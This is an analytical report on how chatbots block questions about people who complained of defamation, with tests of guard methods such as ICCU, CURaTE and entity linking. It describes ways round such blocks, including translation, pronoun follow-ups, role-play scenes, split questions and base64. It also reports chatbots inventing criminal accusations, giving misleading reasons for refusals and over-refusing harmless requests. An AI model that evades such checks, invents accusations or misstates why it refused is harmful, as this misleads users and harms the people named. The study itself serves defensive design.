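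3. When a user asks something, ICCU measures how far its embedding is from the nearest centres. If the average distance is above a threshold, the main model answers as usual.
4. If the distance is below the threshold, a language model reads the rules for the nearest groups and decides whether the question really matches one of them.

The distance in the third step is the average of 1 − cosine over the nearest centres, so it is 0 when the question's embedding points in exactly the same direction as all of them. For Hood, a rule might be that the request concerns his part in the banknote bribery case. Someone could read, correct or delete the rule, which is much harder with a refusal trained into a model's weights.

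Pan and Wang machine-translated the questions into six languages. The table shows the results for the largest test, with 20 blocked authors and 180 permitted ones. Llama 3 8B did the rule checking.

| Language of the question | Blocked questions refused by the classifier | Blocked questions refused by ICCU | Permitted questions refused by ICCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
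| English, reworded | 92.0% | 94.0% | 1.4% |
| Spanish | 71.7% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Italian | 17.0% | 93.7% | 1.4% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Chinese | 6.7% | 90.7% | 27.7% |

The classifier caught all of the original English questions and 92% of the reworded ones, but only 17% in Italian and almost none in Chinese. A guard can therefore pass a demanding test of rewording and still miss most translated questions. The classifier caught six times as many questions in Spanish as in Portuguese, although the two languages are very similar, so closeness to English doesn't explain the pattern. Keeping the name in familiar letters was evidently not enough, since all four Romance languages use the Latin alphabet. Microsoft's election block in Copilot was similarly weaker in Greek than in English.

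ICCU was much steadier across languages because its embedding model was trained on many of them and gives a question and its translation similar embeddings. In Chinese, however, it refused more than a quarter of the questions about permitted authors. Pan and Wang attribute this to Chinese questions about blocked and permitted authors having embeddings that are too similar. A stricter threshold for Chinese might reduce these refusals, but would probably let through more questions about blocked authors.

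These figures measure how often the guard stepped in. A question it missed is not necessarily a leak, because the main model might have refused by itself or not known the answer. The permitted questions were about authors with different names, so they don't test how the guard handles namesakes. A rule that describes a person's life could help distinguish Brian Hood the mayor from a plumber with the same name, but only if the question contains some hint of which one the user means.

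ICCU does seem to handle a growing list of requests. In a separate test in English, Pan and Wang added 20 requests one after another, each covering five authors. The refusal rate for any earlier request changed by no more than two percentage points as the list grew, and wrong refusals stayed between 2% and 5%. The facts remain in the main model, so nothing else stops it from answering a question that gets past ICCU.

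### Political figures in six languages

Tests with invented authors don't show how commercial systems treat real people in different languages. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), where the model supported the language. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% described the wrong person or were otherwise unreliable.

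To find out whether a block came from the model or from software outside it, the researchers separated error messages and canned replies, which suggest outside software, from refusals in varied wording. They identified canned replies by looking for exactly the same text in answers about different people. Only DeepSeek and Gemini produced error messages, and Gemini produced far more with its default safety filters on. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned replies, and the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan occasionally did too. Every model also produced some refusals in varied wording.

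Refusal rates varied with both the language of the prompt and the person it was about. The Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, so testing them only in English would have missed many of their refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen, from Chinese companies, refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, but the language they refused most often in was Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

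Higher refusal rates in one language don't always mean a stricter block, because some of the responses counted as refusals were admissions of ignorance. The researchers' list misspelled Clara Petacci, the name of Mussolini's mistress, as "Clara Petei", and Mistral's model mentioned the limits of its training data in reply. The automated judge counted this as a refusal. It also counted an answer from Gemini that described two men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, although this is arguably the best possible answer when people share a name.

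Noels and colleagues also counted omissions, which they defined as cases where at least 80% of the models linked a person to a particular crime, or to supporting or violating a human right or development goal, and one model did not. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such links. The evidence is thin, because the models reached 80% agreement on only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were short in general. But a block could work by omission, and a tester who counts only refusals would miss it. For Hood, an answer that left out only the false story would be better than a refusal.

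### Criticism of named leaders

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions about online speech, varied the person and the country but kept every question in English. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), its researchers queried ten models in March 2026 about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, and the other five, including Chile and Japan, do not.

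When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' additional filters, so these refusals probably came mostly from the models themselves. When asked for an opinion about a leader, the models refused at rates that did not differ significantly between the two groups. Refusals therefore depended on the request as well as the person, which would be unusual for a simple block on a name.

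ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but not the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Some models justified such refusals with a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump. The Oversight Board warns that these explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused. The same caution applies when a chatbot cites privacy as its reason for not discussing a complainant.

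The Board's data could also help show whether refusals survive indirect reference. Its researchers asked about each leader both by name and by office, for example "Gabriel Boric" and "the President" of Chile. The design included 1,000 requests for flyers and limericks about named people and another 1,000 about offices. The report does not compare the refusal rates for these two groups. Similar rates would be good evidence that refusals about very famous people survive a change from name to description, at least when the description identifies the person this easily.

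Language can also change an answer without producing a refusal. ABC News describes another study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The answer in English was that China is not generally considered one, while the answer in Chinese was that it depends on the definition of democracy.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They also varied the language, but did not vary named people. Models from Chinese companies refused considerably more often when the request concerned China. When the requests were in Chinese, responses shifted from open refusals towards deflections, which avoid a request without openly declining it. A tester who searches answers for phrases such as "I can't discuss" would count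 these deflections as answers, and could wrongly conclude that a block had failed in Chinese.

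## Role-play and conversations of several turns

A block that stops every direct question about a person can still fail over a conversation, because an earlier turn can supply the name that a later question leaves out. The best documented case involves Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against companies' diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. He sued Meta in April 2025 over statements by its chatbot, Meta AI. The suit was settled without a trial, so much of the account below is his allegation. But his complaint contains many screenshots, and Meta apologised for what the chatbot had produced.

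### Starbuck v. Meta

According to Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025), someone replied to him on X on 5 August 2024 with a screenshot of Meta AI's answers. The chatbot had placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He says he was in Tennessee that day and had publicly dismissed QAnon. When he questioned Meta AI himself, it also said he had been arrested for a misdemeanour, although he says he has never been arrested.

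His lawyers wrote to Meta the same day. He alleges that over the following week the chatbot told several other people he had been at the Capitol. On 23 August a lawyer for Meta said by phone that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and considered the matter closed. In December the chatbot repeated the riot story to a relative and a colleague.

By April 2025, Meta AI's website was answering written questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." That month he asked Meta AI, without giving a name, who was credited with changing DEI at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. It named him, and in reply to his next message it said that his past included involvement in the riot.

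A colleague of Starbuck's tried Meta AI's voice feature on about 21 April. It allegedly said that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck then recorded his own spoken conversation with it. It repeated the false claims and, when asked what they implied, advised companies not to hire him and suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights. The most damaging statements came late in the conversation and built on the chatbot's earlier errors.

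Starbuck also objected to the written refusal. He argued that it led users to wonder what he had done to get his name banned. He said he had wanted a correction that didn't permanently remove him from Meta AI.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X within days of the filing. Deseret News quotes him as saying "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem". By that Friday, Meta AI had stopped giving the canned reply, at least to simple questions. It now described Starbuck's career and campaigns, mentioned the lawsuit, and acknowledged that it had falsely connected him with the riot.

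This was close to the correction he had asked for, so refusing was probably never Meta's only option. He says in his complaint that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were already describing the riot story as a Meta AI error and citing public sources. None of this shows that Meta had removed the false association from its model's weights, because a chatbot that looks up recent news can answer correctly while the old error remains in the model.

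The two sides settled in August 2025. Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team on political bias and invented statements, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. He had asked for more than $5 million. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta declined to comment on any financial terms. The settlement did not resolve whether blocking a name is an adequate response to a complaint.

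### How the name enters a conversation

A chatbot can answer a question about "he" because the software normally sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. If the model's previous answer named Starbuck, the model receives that name along with the new question. A check outside the model may receive much less of the conversation. The table shows how five kinds of check would probably handle a question that describes Starbuck, followed by one that refers to him only as "he".

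| Check | Question that describes him | Follow-up that says "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Name search in the latest question | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Name search in each answer | Stops the answer if it names him | Stops the answer only if it repeats the name |
| Name search in the whole conversation | Lets the question through | Stops it, along with every later question |
| Guard model that reads the latest question | Stops it if the guard recognises him | Can't tell who "he" is |
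| Guard model that reads the whole conversation | Stops it if the guard recognises him | Probably stops it |

Starbuck's two questions fit the first row best. A filter that searches answers, as ChatGPT's does, would have cut off the first reply when his name appeared. This exchange suggests that the block was triggered mainly by questions, although his complaint describes the fix as wiping his name from Meta AI's written responses.

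That reading is uncertain, because the complaint doesn't give the wording of his second message, the exact day or the product he used. It presents the exchange as an example of what happened when a user did not give his full name, so the message may have said "he" or "Starbuck". The block also may not have been active in that product then.

In Parvini's *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (2025), Starbuck says that Meta AI still included his name in news stories, which let users ask for more about him. Someone who had never heard of him could ask for the day's news, see his name in a headline and ask who he was, without having to describe him first.

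Searching the whole conversation for the name would close this gap, but it would also block unrelated requests. Suppose a user asks for ten headlines, one of which mentions Starbuck, and then asks for a soup recipe. The search would block the recipe because the name is still in the conversation. Ignoring older turns would avoid this, but then a user who returned to the headline later would get an answer.

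A guard model can avoid this by working out whether the latest question refers to Starbuck or has moved on to soup, but it has to read more text to do so. If each turn adds 300 tokens, a guard that reads only the newest turn processes 6,000 tokens over 20 turns, while one that rereads the whole conversation each turn processes 63,000, unless it can reuse its earlier work. A company might limit the guard to the last few turns to save money, but that brings back the problem of the user who returns to an old headline.

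A refusal trained into the model doesn't have this problem, since the model already processes the whole conversation. The follow-up may even be easier for it than the description, because Starbuck's name is in the text by then. With the description, the model has to identify him through the kind of two-step recall discussed earlier.

A refusal is also less likely at that point because the model has just answered a question about the same man. Singh and colleagues created this situation in their tests to encourage further answers. The training examples may also all have been single questions containing the name, which would weaken the refusal further. Nobody seems to have measured how often a refusal taught for a named person survives when "he" replaces the name.

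### A separate block for each channel

Meta launched the voice feature in late September 2024, about a month after its lawyer described the "enhancements". In April 2025 the website refused to discuss Starbuck, but the voice feature was still repeating the false story about ten days after the date of his screenshot. The simplest explanation is that Meta had added the block to the software for written chat but not to the software for speech. Speech recognition may instead have written his name in a form that the block didn't match, such as "Robbie Starbucks". Nothing in the complaint shows which explanation is right.

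The ChatGPT and Gemini blocks described earlier did not apply to the API, which few people use directly. In Starbuck's case, both channels were consumer products, and someone who got the canned reply on the website could have opened Instagram and asked aloud instead.

Meta AI was available through Meta's website, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Meta was reportedly planning a separate app. If a block is built into one product's software, the company has to add it separately to every other product, including new ones. A complainant who tests only the website could reasonably conclude that the problem is over. Starbuck says he didn't know the voice feature existed until his colleague told him.

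A refusal in the model's weights would reach every product that uses that version of the model, but it can disappear when the company replaces that version. Starbuck presumes that Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, contained the promised improvements, yet he alleges that the false claims continued in December. Anyone can also download Llama and run a copy, and a block in Meta's own software doesn't affect those copies.

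### Roles assigned to the model or claimed by the user

Whether a model refuses can depend on the character the user asks it to play or the kind of person the user says they are. Neither affects a text filter, which still applied when users said David Mayer was their own name. Refusals that come from the model are less predictable.

*Who’s asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) is an early study of how descriptions of the user affect a model's answers. The researchers tested Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, on 100 harmful requests that another model had rewritten to look less harmful. Llama answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of them. The researchers then placed about 100 first-person statements before each request, describing the user as curious, selfish, law-abiding and so on. Most of the unflattering descriptions made Llama answer less often, and curiosity was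 the only flattering one that significantly increased its answers.

Changing the model's activations had a larger effect. The model answered 52% of the requests when the researchers pushed the activations away from the direction for a selfish user. This did more than pushing directly against refusal. With some of these changes, the model also seemed to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. The figures are approximate because human raters agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful.

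The model doesn't need to assume good intent to answer a question about Brian Hood, but the user's identity could matter if the company wanted exceptions, such as letting Hood check what the chatbot says about him. The model can't verify a user's claimed identity from the text alone.

Newer work on giving the model itself a role has found mixed results. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They tested each model at ten points in the conversations with harmful requests and with harmless ones that sound dangerous. At the start, models playing a character answered more of the harmful requests than models without a role, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

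As the conversations went on, models playing a role refused more harmful requests, approaching the refusal rate of a model with no role. The researchers suggest that the character description has less influence as text accumulates, so the model gradually returns to its usual behaviour. Long conversations therefore don't always make a model less likely to refuse. But when the user spent the conversation interviewing the character, the model also refused more harmless requests.

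Requests for information about public or fictional people were among those with the largest increases. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager from the film *Juno*, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address after 102 rounds. Without the role, it explained that she lives in a cartoon world. These results are the closest evidence in these studies on refusals about particular people, but they concern over-blocking. The requests were for private details, and none of the people was on a block list.

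In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues argue that earlier work had overestimated the effect of roles. They gave 16 open models 15 identities based on gender, race, religion or disability and asked them to do harmless tasks. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.1 8B only 6%. The choice of model and task strongly affected refusals, and the effect of the identity generally shrank as models became more capable. However, Gemma 2 9B still refused 13% of these requests when it had an identity, compared with almost none when it didn't.

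Roles can also reduce refusals. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between groups with meaningless names, a task it often refused. Adding one sentence that made the model either agreeable or sceptical sharply reduced the refusals. Because these opposite personalities had the same effect, the presence of a role may have mattered more than its content, though this result comes from one model on one unusual task.

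None of these studies assigns a role and then asks about a blocked person, and *RWKU*'s role-play questions only had the user claim to be a fan. The courtroom scene from the first section, in which the banknote company's former finance chief gives evidence, would be a harder test. A script opens with a setting or a character's name, so a shallow refusal that depends on the opening words may not appear. The model could also give the witness an invented name but keep the rest of Hood's biography, so a search of the answer for his name would miss it.

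Testers would need a rule for scoring such scenes. If the witness confesses to taking part in the bribery, the confession is a character's line rather than a factual claim, but readers who recognise Hood may believe it. When the complaint is about libel, it seems sensible to count a false confession as a leak if the scene identifies the real person and doesn't make clear that the confession is invented.

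### Comparing single questions with whole conversations

Developers increasingly test whole conversations as well as single requests. The published comparisons below measure refusals of harmful requests, and none concerns named complainants. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026. In its conversation tests, another Claude model plays a user who follows a plan written by policy experts and gradually steers towards something harmful. The table shows how often Fable 5.1 responded safely or appropriately through the API without extra instructions and on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions.

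| Subject | API: single requests | API: conversations | claude.ai: single requests | claude.ai: conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

The conversation figures are less precise than the others; the 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way. Anthropic tested without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so ordinary users should see fewer failures.

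The number of turns alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 99.3% to 60%. If every turn had an independent 99.3% chance of a safe response, a ten-turn conversation would have a 93% chance of being safe throughout. That chance would fall to 60% only after about 73 turns. The conversations may contain harder requests, and Anthropic grades them by different rules. Earlier turns may also change how the model treats later ones.

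Anthropic's reviewers saw some signs of this. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. The reviewers say these patterns were not pervasive. The model also did worse than its predecessor in conversations about tracking and surveillance. That is the test category closest to questions about individuals, but it still tests harmful requests.

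The large improvement on claude.ai suggests that written instructions can help a model keep to a limit over several turns, so an instruction not to discuss Hood might hold up similarly well. The improvement is also another example of one model behaving differently in two channels.

Conversations don't lower refusal rates in every test. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single requests with longer tasks in which models use software tools. Across eight models, refusal rates differed between the two settings by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and four models refused more often in the longer tasks. The two tests were built separately, and working through a task with tools is different from responding to a user who keeps changing the question.

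A model's score on single questions is a useful but imperfect guide to how it will do in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two, where 1 would mean both tests ranked the models in the same order. GLM-4-32B came sixth on single questions and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A company that used only single questions to choose a model for handling complainants could therefore pick the wrong one.

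OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when harm emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request. In a separate post, OpenAI says it has also improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. That could matter for refusals tied to a name if a chatbot remembers earlier chats, since a user might mention Starbuck on Monday and ask about "him" on Tuesday.

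All these tests measure whether a model notices that a conversation is becoming harmful. A name-triggered refusal requires the model to keep track of who the conversation is about and continue to apply the block. Current models are good at working out what a pronoun refers to, so keeping track of the person may be easier than detecting a hidden harmful purpose. Continuing to apply the block may be harder, because a follow-up about Starbuck's past contains nothing that would normally lead to a refusal.

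A test for named people could count failures the way *TAF-MED* (2026) does. That paper studies medical conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. It separates answers that are unsafe at the first turn from conversations that become unsafe after a safe first answer. Suppose testers hold 200 conversations about a blocked person. Ten leak at the first turn, and 57 of the other 190 leak later. The first-turn leak rate is 5%, but the rate for whole conversations is 33.5%, and 30% of the conversations that started safely leaked later.

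Training can reduce failures over several turns, though refusals of harmless requests may rise. *TRACE* (2026) presents a defence against harmful requests spread over a conversation and compares it with an earlier defence called W-DOOR. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 5.5% of harmless requests before training with either defence.

| Defence | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
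|---|---|---|
| W-DOOR | 59.3% | 11.8% |
| *TRACE*, mildest setting | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| *TRACE*, strictest setting | 23.6% | 47.5% |

At its mildest setting, *TRACE* roughly halved the attacks' success rate and refused almost no more harmless requests than W-DOOR. The strictest setting stopped only a few more attacks but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Those harmless requests were single messages, so the figures don't show how often the model would wrongly refuse partway through an innocent conversation, such as one about a plumber called Brian Hood.

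## Blocking the person instead of the name: methods, costs and tests

Many of the leaks in earlier sections occur because the company wants to block a person, but the block responds to a name or to a few hundred example questions. A stronger design would first work out whom a question or answer is about, then decide what the system may say about them. Methods for this exist, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on real complainants.

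### Entity linking

Entity linking matches each mention of a person to one record in a database, or to none. The block list then holds a record number instead of a name. A system could check a question in four steps:

1. It finds the words that may refer to a person, such as "Brian Hood", "the mayor" and "he", and groups those that seem to mean the same one.
2. It retrieves the records that could match. Each lists a person's known names, in several alphabets if possible, along with offices, employers and dates.
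3. It estimates how likely each record is, based on how often people use the name for that person and how well the rest of the text fits.
4. It picks the best match, or none if every match is weak, and checks whether that record is on the block list.

Suppose 60% of questions with the name "Brian Hood" are about the mayor and 40% are about other people. Suppose also that the word "bribery" appears in 20% of the questions about the mayor and 1% of the others. When a question contains that word, the probability that it is about the mayor is

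(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 97%

If the word is "plumber", which might appear in 0.1% of questions about the mayor and 3% of the others, the probability falls to about 5%. A request to alphabetize a guest list contains no clue, so the probability stays at around 60%. The linker can't determine whether the name on the list is the mayor's, but blocking the request would protect nobody.

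Linking works well with other alphabets because the record can list "Брайан Худ" as one of Hood's names. Descriptions are harder to link. "The mayor of Hepburn Shire" meant Hood in early 2023 but means someone else in other years, so the linker needs dates and an estimate of which year the user has in mind.

The database is the weak point. Most people called Brian Hood have no public record, so a linker will tend to match a mention of any of them to the Brian Hood who has one, unless it requires strong evidence for a match. A private complainant also has no record until the company creates one. To do that, the company has to store a home town, an employer and perhaps family details for someone who complained about how it handles personal data.

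### Comparing meanings with CURaTE

A company can also compare each new question with the questions it has decided not to answer, instead of using a database. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) do this in *CURaTE* with a small embedding model of about 109 million weights, which they train before any complaint arrives. The first stage of ICCU also works on embeddings.

The researchers started from 6,000 ordinary questions and had another model write rewordings with the same answer and look-alikes with different answers. A rewording of "Why did Brian Hood go to prison?" might be "What crime put Brian Hood in jail?", while a look-alike might be "Why did Brian Hood go into politics?" Each of the resulting 18,000 pairs contributes this amount to the training loss:

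L = ½ × [y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, 0.5 − d)²]

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and y is 1 for a rewording and 0 for a look-alike. A rewording adds to the loss whenever d is above zero, so training pulls the two questions together. A look-alike adds to the loss only when d is below 0.5, so training pushes the two questions apart until d reaches 0.5.

When a complaint arrives, the system stores the embeddings of the questions to block. It then compares each user question with all of them. If the highest cosine similarity reaches a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the test set, the system replies with one of 229 stock refusals. Otherwise the main model answers as usual, with its weights unchanged. Adding a batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about three to five and a half minutes for methods that retrain the main model. The check added 0.01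 seconds to each question.

One of the four test sets, RETURN, comes close to what a complainant needs. For each of 30 real people with Wikipedia pages, it has ten questions the system must refuse and ten it must answer. On reworded questions from all four sets, CURaTE blocked 93% of those it should have. Its precision, the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked, was 90%. Replacing the look-alike questions in training with random ones raised the first figure to 99.8% but lowered precision to 58%.

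With the threshold fixed at 0.8, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share caught, was 0.96 for the invented authors in TOFU and 0.84 for the real people in RETURN. RETURN was probably harder because its blocked and permitted questions concern the same person and differ only in the fact requested.

Bae and colleagues also tried to get past the block on RETURN's people. At a threshold of 0.8, the system caught 78% of questions wrapped in a role-play and 41% of questions split into several pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these rates to 96% and more than 65%, but a lower threshold also blocks more permitted questions. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into a string of random-looking characters, defeated the system much more often. A company could fix that by decoding such text first.

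The researchers wrote near-miss questions to check for over-blocking, but those based on questions about people contained no names, so the tests don't show how CURaTE treats namesakes. They also didn't test descriptions separately. A small embedding model may well fail to place "the former finance chief of the banknote printer" near "Brian Hood". A company could first run an entity linker to replace the description with the name, or store likely descriptions along with the blocked questions. CURaTE may also fail on translated questions, since ICCU's rival, a classifier trained on English questions, did badly in other languages.

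Searches could also slow down as the number of stored embeddings grows. Comparing a question with a million of them took 623 milliseconds. A faster approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries, so it could miss some questions that should be blocked.

### Reading the conversation and the draft answer

A guard model that reads the whole conversation can trace a pronoun back to a name. If it also reads the draft answer, it has the details that the draft adds. For example, a courtroom scene may give the witness an invented name but include his employer, job and crime.

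The company can also give the guard a short description of the complainant and the disputed claim, so that even a small guard can identify who was mayor of Hepburn Shire. But the guard can't process every complainant's description each time. Bae and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method by Thaker and colleagues, in which a second model compares the draft with the material to be blocked. They add that such methods generally perform poorly except with very large models. A practical system would probably use linking or embeddings to select a few likely complainants, then have the guard check only for those.

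Checking a draft delays the answer, because the user can't see text that the guard hasn't approved. Releasing the answer one sentence at a time shortens the wait, but a libel can span two sentences. "The finance chief was Brian Hood" is harmless on its own, and "He later served 30 months" doesn't identify anyone. To detect the libel, the guard has to check each new sentence together with the text the user has already seen.

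### Blocking the false claim

Hood complained about a false claim that he had been sentenced to prison, and a block could be limited to that claim. The software would split the draft into separate claims, identify whom each one is about, and check whether any of them says Hood was sentenced to prison. The table applies this method to the false story about Hood.

| Sentence in the draft | What a good check would do |
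|---|---|
| "Hood went to prison for bribery." | Remove it |
| "The mayor of Hepburn Shire served 30 months." | Remove it, if the check can tell whom it describes |
| "Hood reported the bribery, and prosecutors never charged him." | Keep it |
| "ChatGPT once said, falsely, that Hood went to prison." | Keep it |
| "Some sources say that Hood went to prison." | Remove it, since repeating a libel can be libellous too |
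| A new false accusation on another subject | Miss it |

A search for "Hood" near "prison" would treat the first, fourth and fifth sentences alike. Telling them apart requires a model that judges whether one text implies another, like the one Xiang and colleagues used for scoring. A rule about Schrems's birthday could forbid every date except the right one, which would catch wrong dates nobody had seen before.

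The closest method researchers have tested is GUARD, which Bae and colleagues compare with their own. It finds the stored request that best matches the question, then stops the model from writing the words in that request but allows the rest of the answer. Its matching is poor, with a precision of about 35%, but a false alarm does less harm when it removes only a few words. GUARD also added 25.5 seconds to each question. Bae and colleagues suggest combining its selective blocking with their more accurate matching. Blocking words is still cruder than blocking a claim, because the model can make the same accusation in other words.

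The last row of the table is the most serious problem, as Robby Starbuck's second lawsuit shows. He sued Google in October 2025 over statements by its AI products. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 statements that Starbuck says the products made in about nine weeks, including invented sexual assaults, a shooting and a criminal record. Google has not argued that any of them is true. Four of the 22 put him at the Capitol riot, so a perfect block on that claim would have missed the other 18. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the falsehoods in his earlier case against Meta also seem to have been largely different from these.

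Bae and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tested CURaTE on common misconceptions. A model that stops giving one wrong answer may give another, so they measured how closely its replies resembled a refusal. That score rose from about 0.54 to 0.99, but the quality score fell from about 0.70 to 0.59 on similar-looking questions that the system should have answered.

A broader rule would work better for someone like Starbuck. The system could withhold any accusation that he committed a crime or serious misconduct unless a reliable source supports it. It would have to look for sources, and once it found them it could often answer correctly instead of refusing.

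### Looking the facts up

The best-known example is the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority.

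By then OpenAI had released a model that searched the web, which the complaint concedes might make the false story less likely to recur. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story when asked about Holmen, a change noyb attributed to web search. Search therefore seems to have kept the story out of ChatGPT's answers without any block on his name. heise adds that noyb suspected the data behind the error was still there, and the old conversation also remained available through a permanent link.

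noyb asked for more than better answers. It wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen. While the investigation ran, it wanted a temporary limit on the processing of his data. In practice, a name block might be the quickest way to impose such a limit, even though noyb rejects blocking as a permanent answer.

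Unlike refusing, looking facts up preserves true information and can correct made-up claims that nobody has complained about yet. It should also be less sensitive to wording, because a search for "mayor of Hepburn Shire 2023" will probably return Hood's name. But it works only when the system searches, and a company that uses the model through an API may not have search switched on. For a private person, a search may also find nothing, and then the model has to report that instead of inventing an answer.

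Search can also create a new libel by attaching a real article to the wrong company. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court dealt with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Asked about a publishing house and the German word for "scam", Google had replied that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned another business and did not mention the publisher.

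James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar allegation in an American lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says an AI Overview reported that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. Both errors are failures in entity linking or in checking a claim against its source, and a system that looks facts up needs those same steps.

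By the time of the hearing, Google had changed its overview to warn users not to confuse the Munich publisher with the dubious firm. This is probably the best way to fix a mix-up, because it corrects the error while still allowing answers about both companies.

### The price of a stricter block

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions about Hood and 10,000 about people with similar names. It flags 95% of the questions about Hood and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If every missed question reveals the blocked content, there will be 50 leaks and 200 wrongful blocks. Wrongful blocks outnumber leaks four to one, even though the false alarm rate is lower than the miss rate, because ten times as many questions concern other people.

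The same imbalance lowers precision. Of the 1,150 questions the system blocks, 950 (83%) should be blocked. In a test with 1,000 questions of each kind, its precision would be 98%. CURaTE's 90% could therefore drop considerably for a complainant with a common name.

A stricter threshold might detect 99% of the questions about Hood, with a 10% false alarm rate. Leaks would fall to 10, but wrongful blocks would rise to 1,000. That is 20 extra wrongful blocks for each leak prevented, so the change makes sense only if a leak does more than 20 times as much harm as a wrongful block. This may be true when the leak is a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, but it seems unlikely when the leak is a wrong birthday.

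The answer also depends on the name. If only 100 questions concern people with names like Holmen's, the stricter setting adds eight wrongful blocks and still prevents 40 leaks.

Combining two checks further changes the tradeoff between detections and false alarms. The next table assumes that each check has a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Leaks | Wrongful blocks |
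|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | 200 |
| Block only if both checks agree | about 98 | 4 |
| Block if either check objects | about 3 | 396 |

Real checks tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual gains would be smaller. For example, an entity linker and an embedding model can both miss an obscure description. The second rule suits a common name with a mild complaint, and the third suits a rare name with a serious one.

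### A test with 120 cells

A proper test would vary the wording, the language and the setting together, since a block may survive each change alone and fail when a user combines them. For Hood, the design could look like this:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Form of reference (5) | Full name; misspelled name; surname with one clue; office; deed |
| Language (6) | English, German, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Yoruba |
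| Setting (4) | Single question; request for a table; courtroom scene; conversation that continues with "he" |

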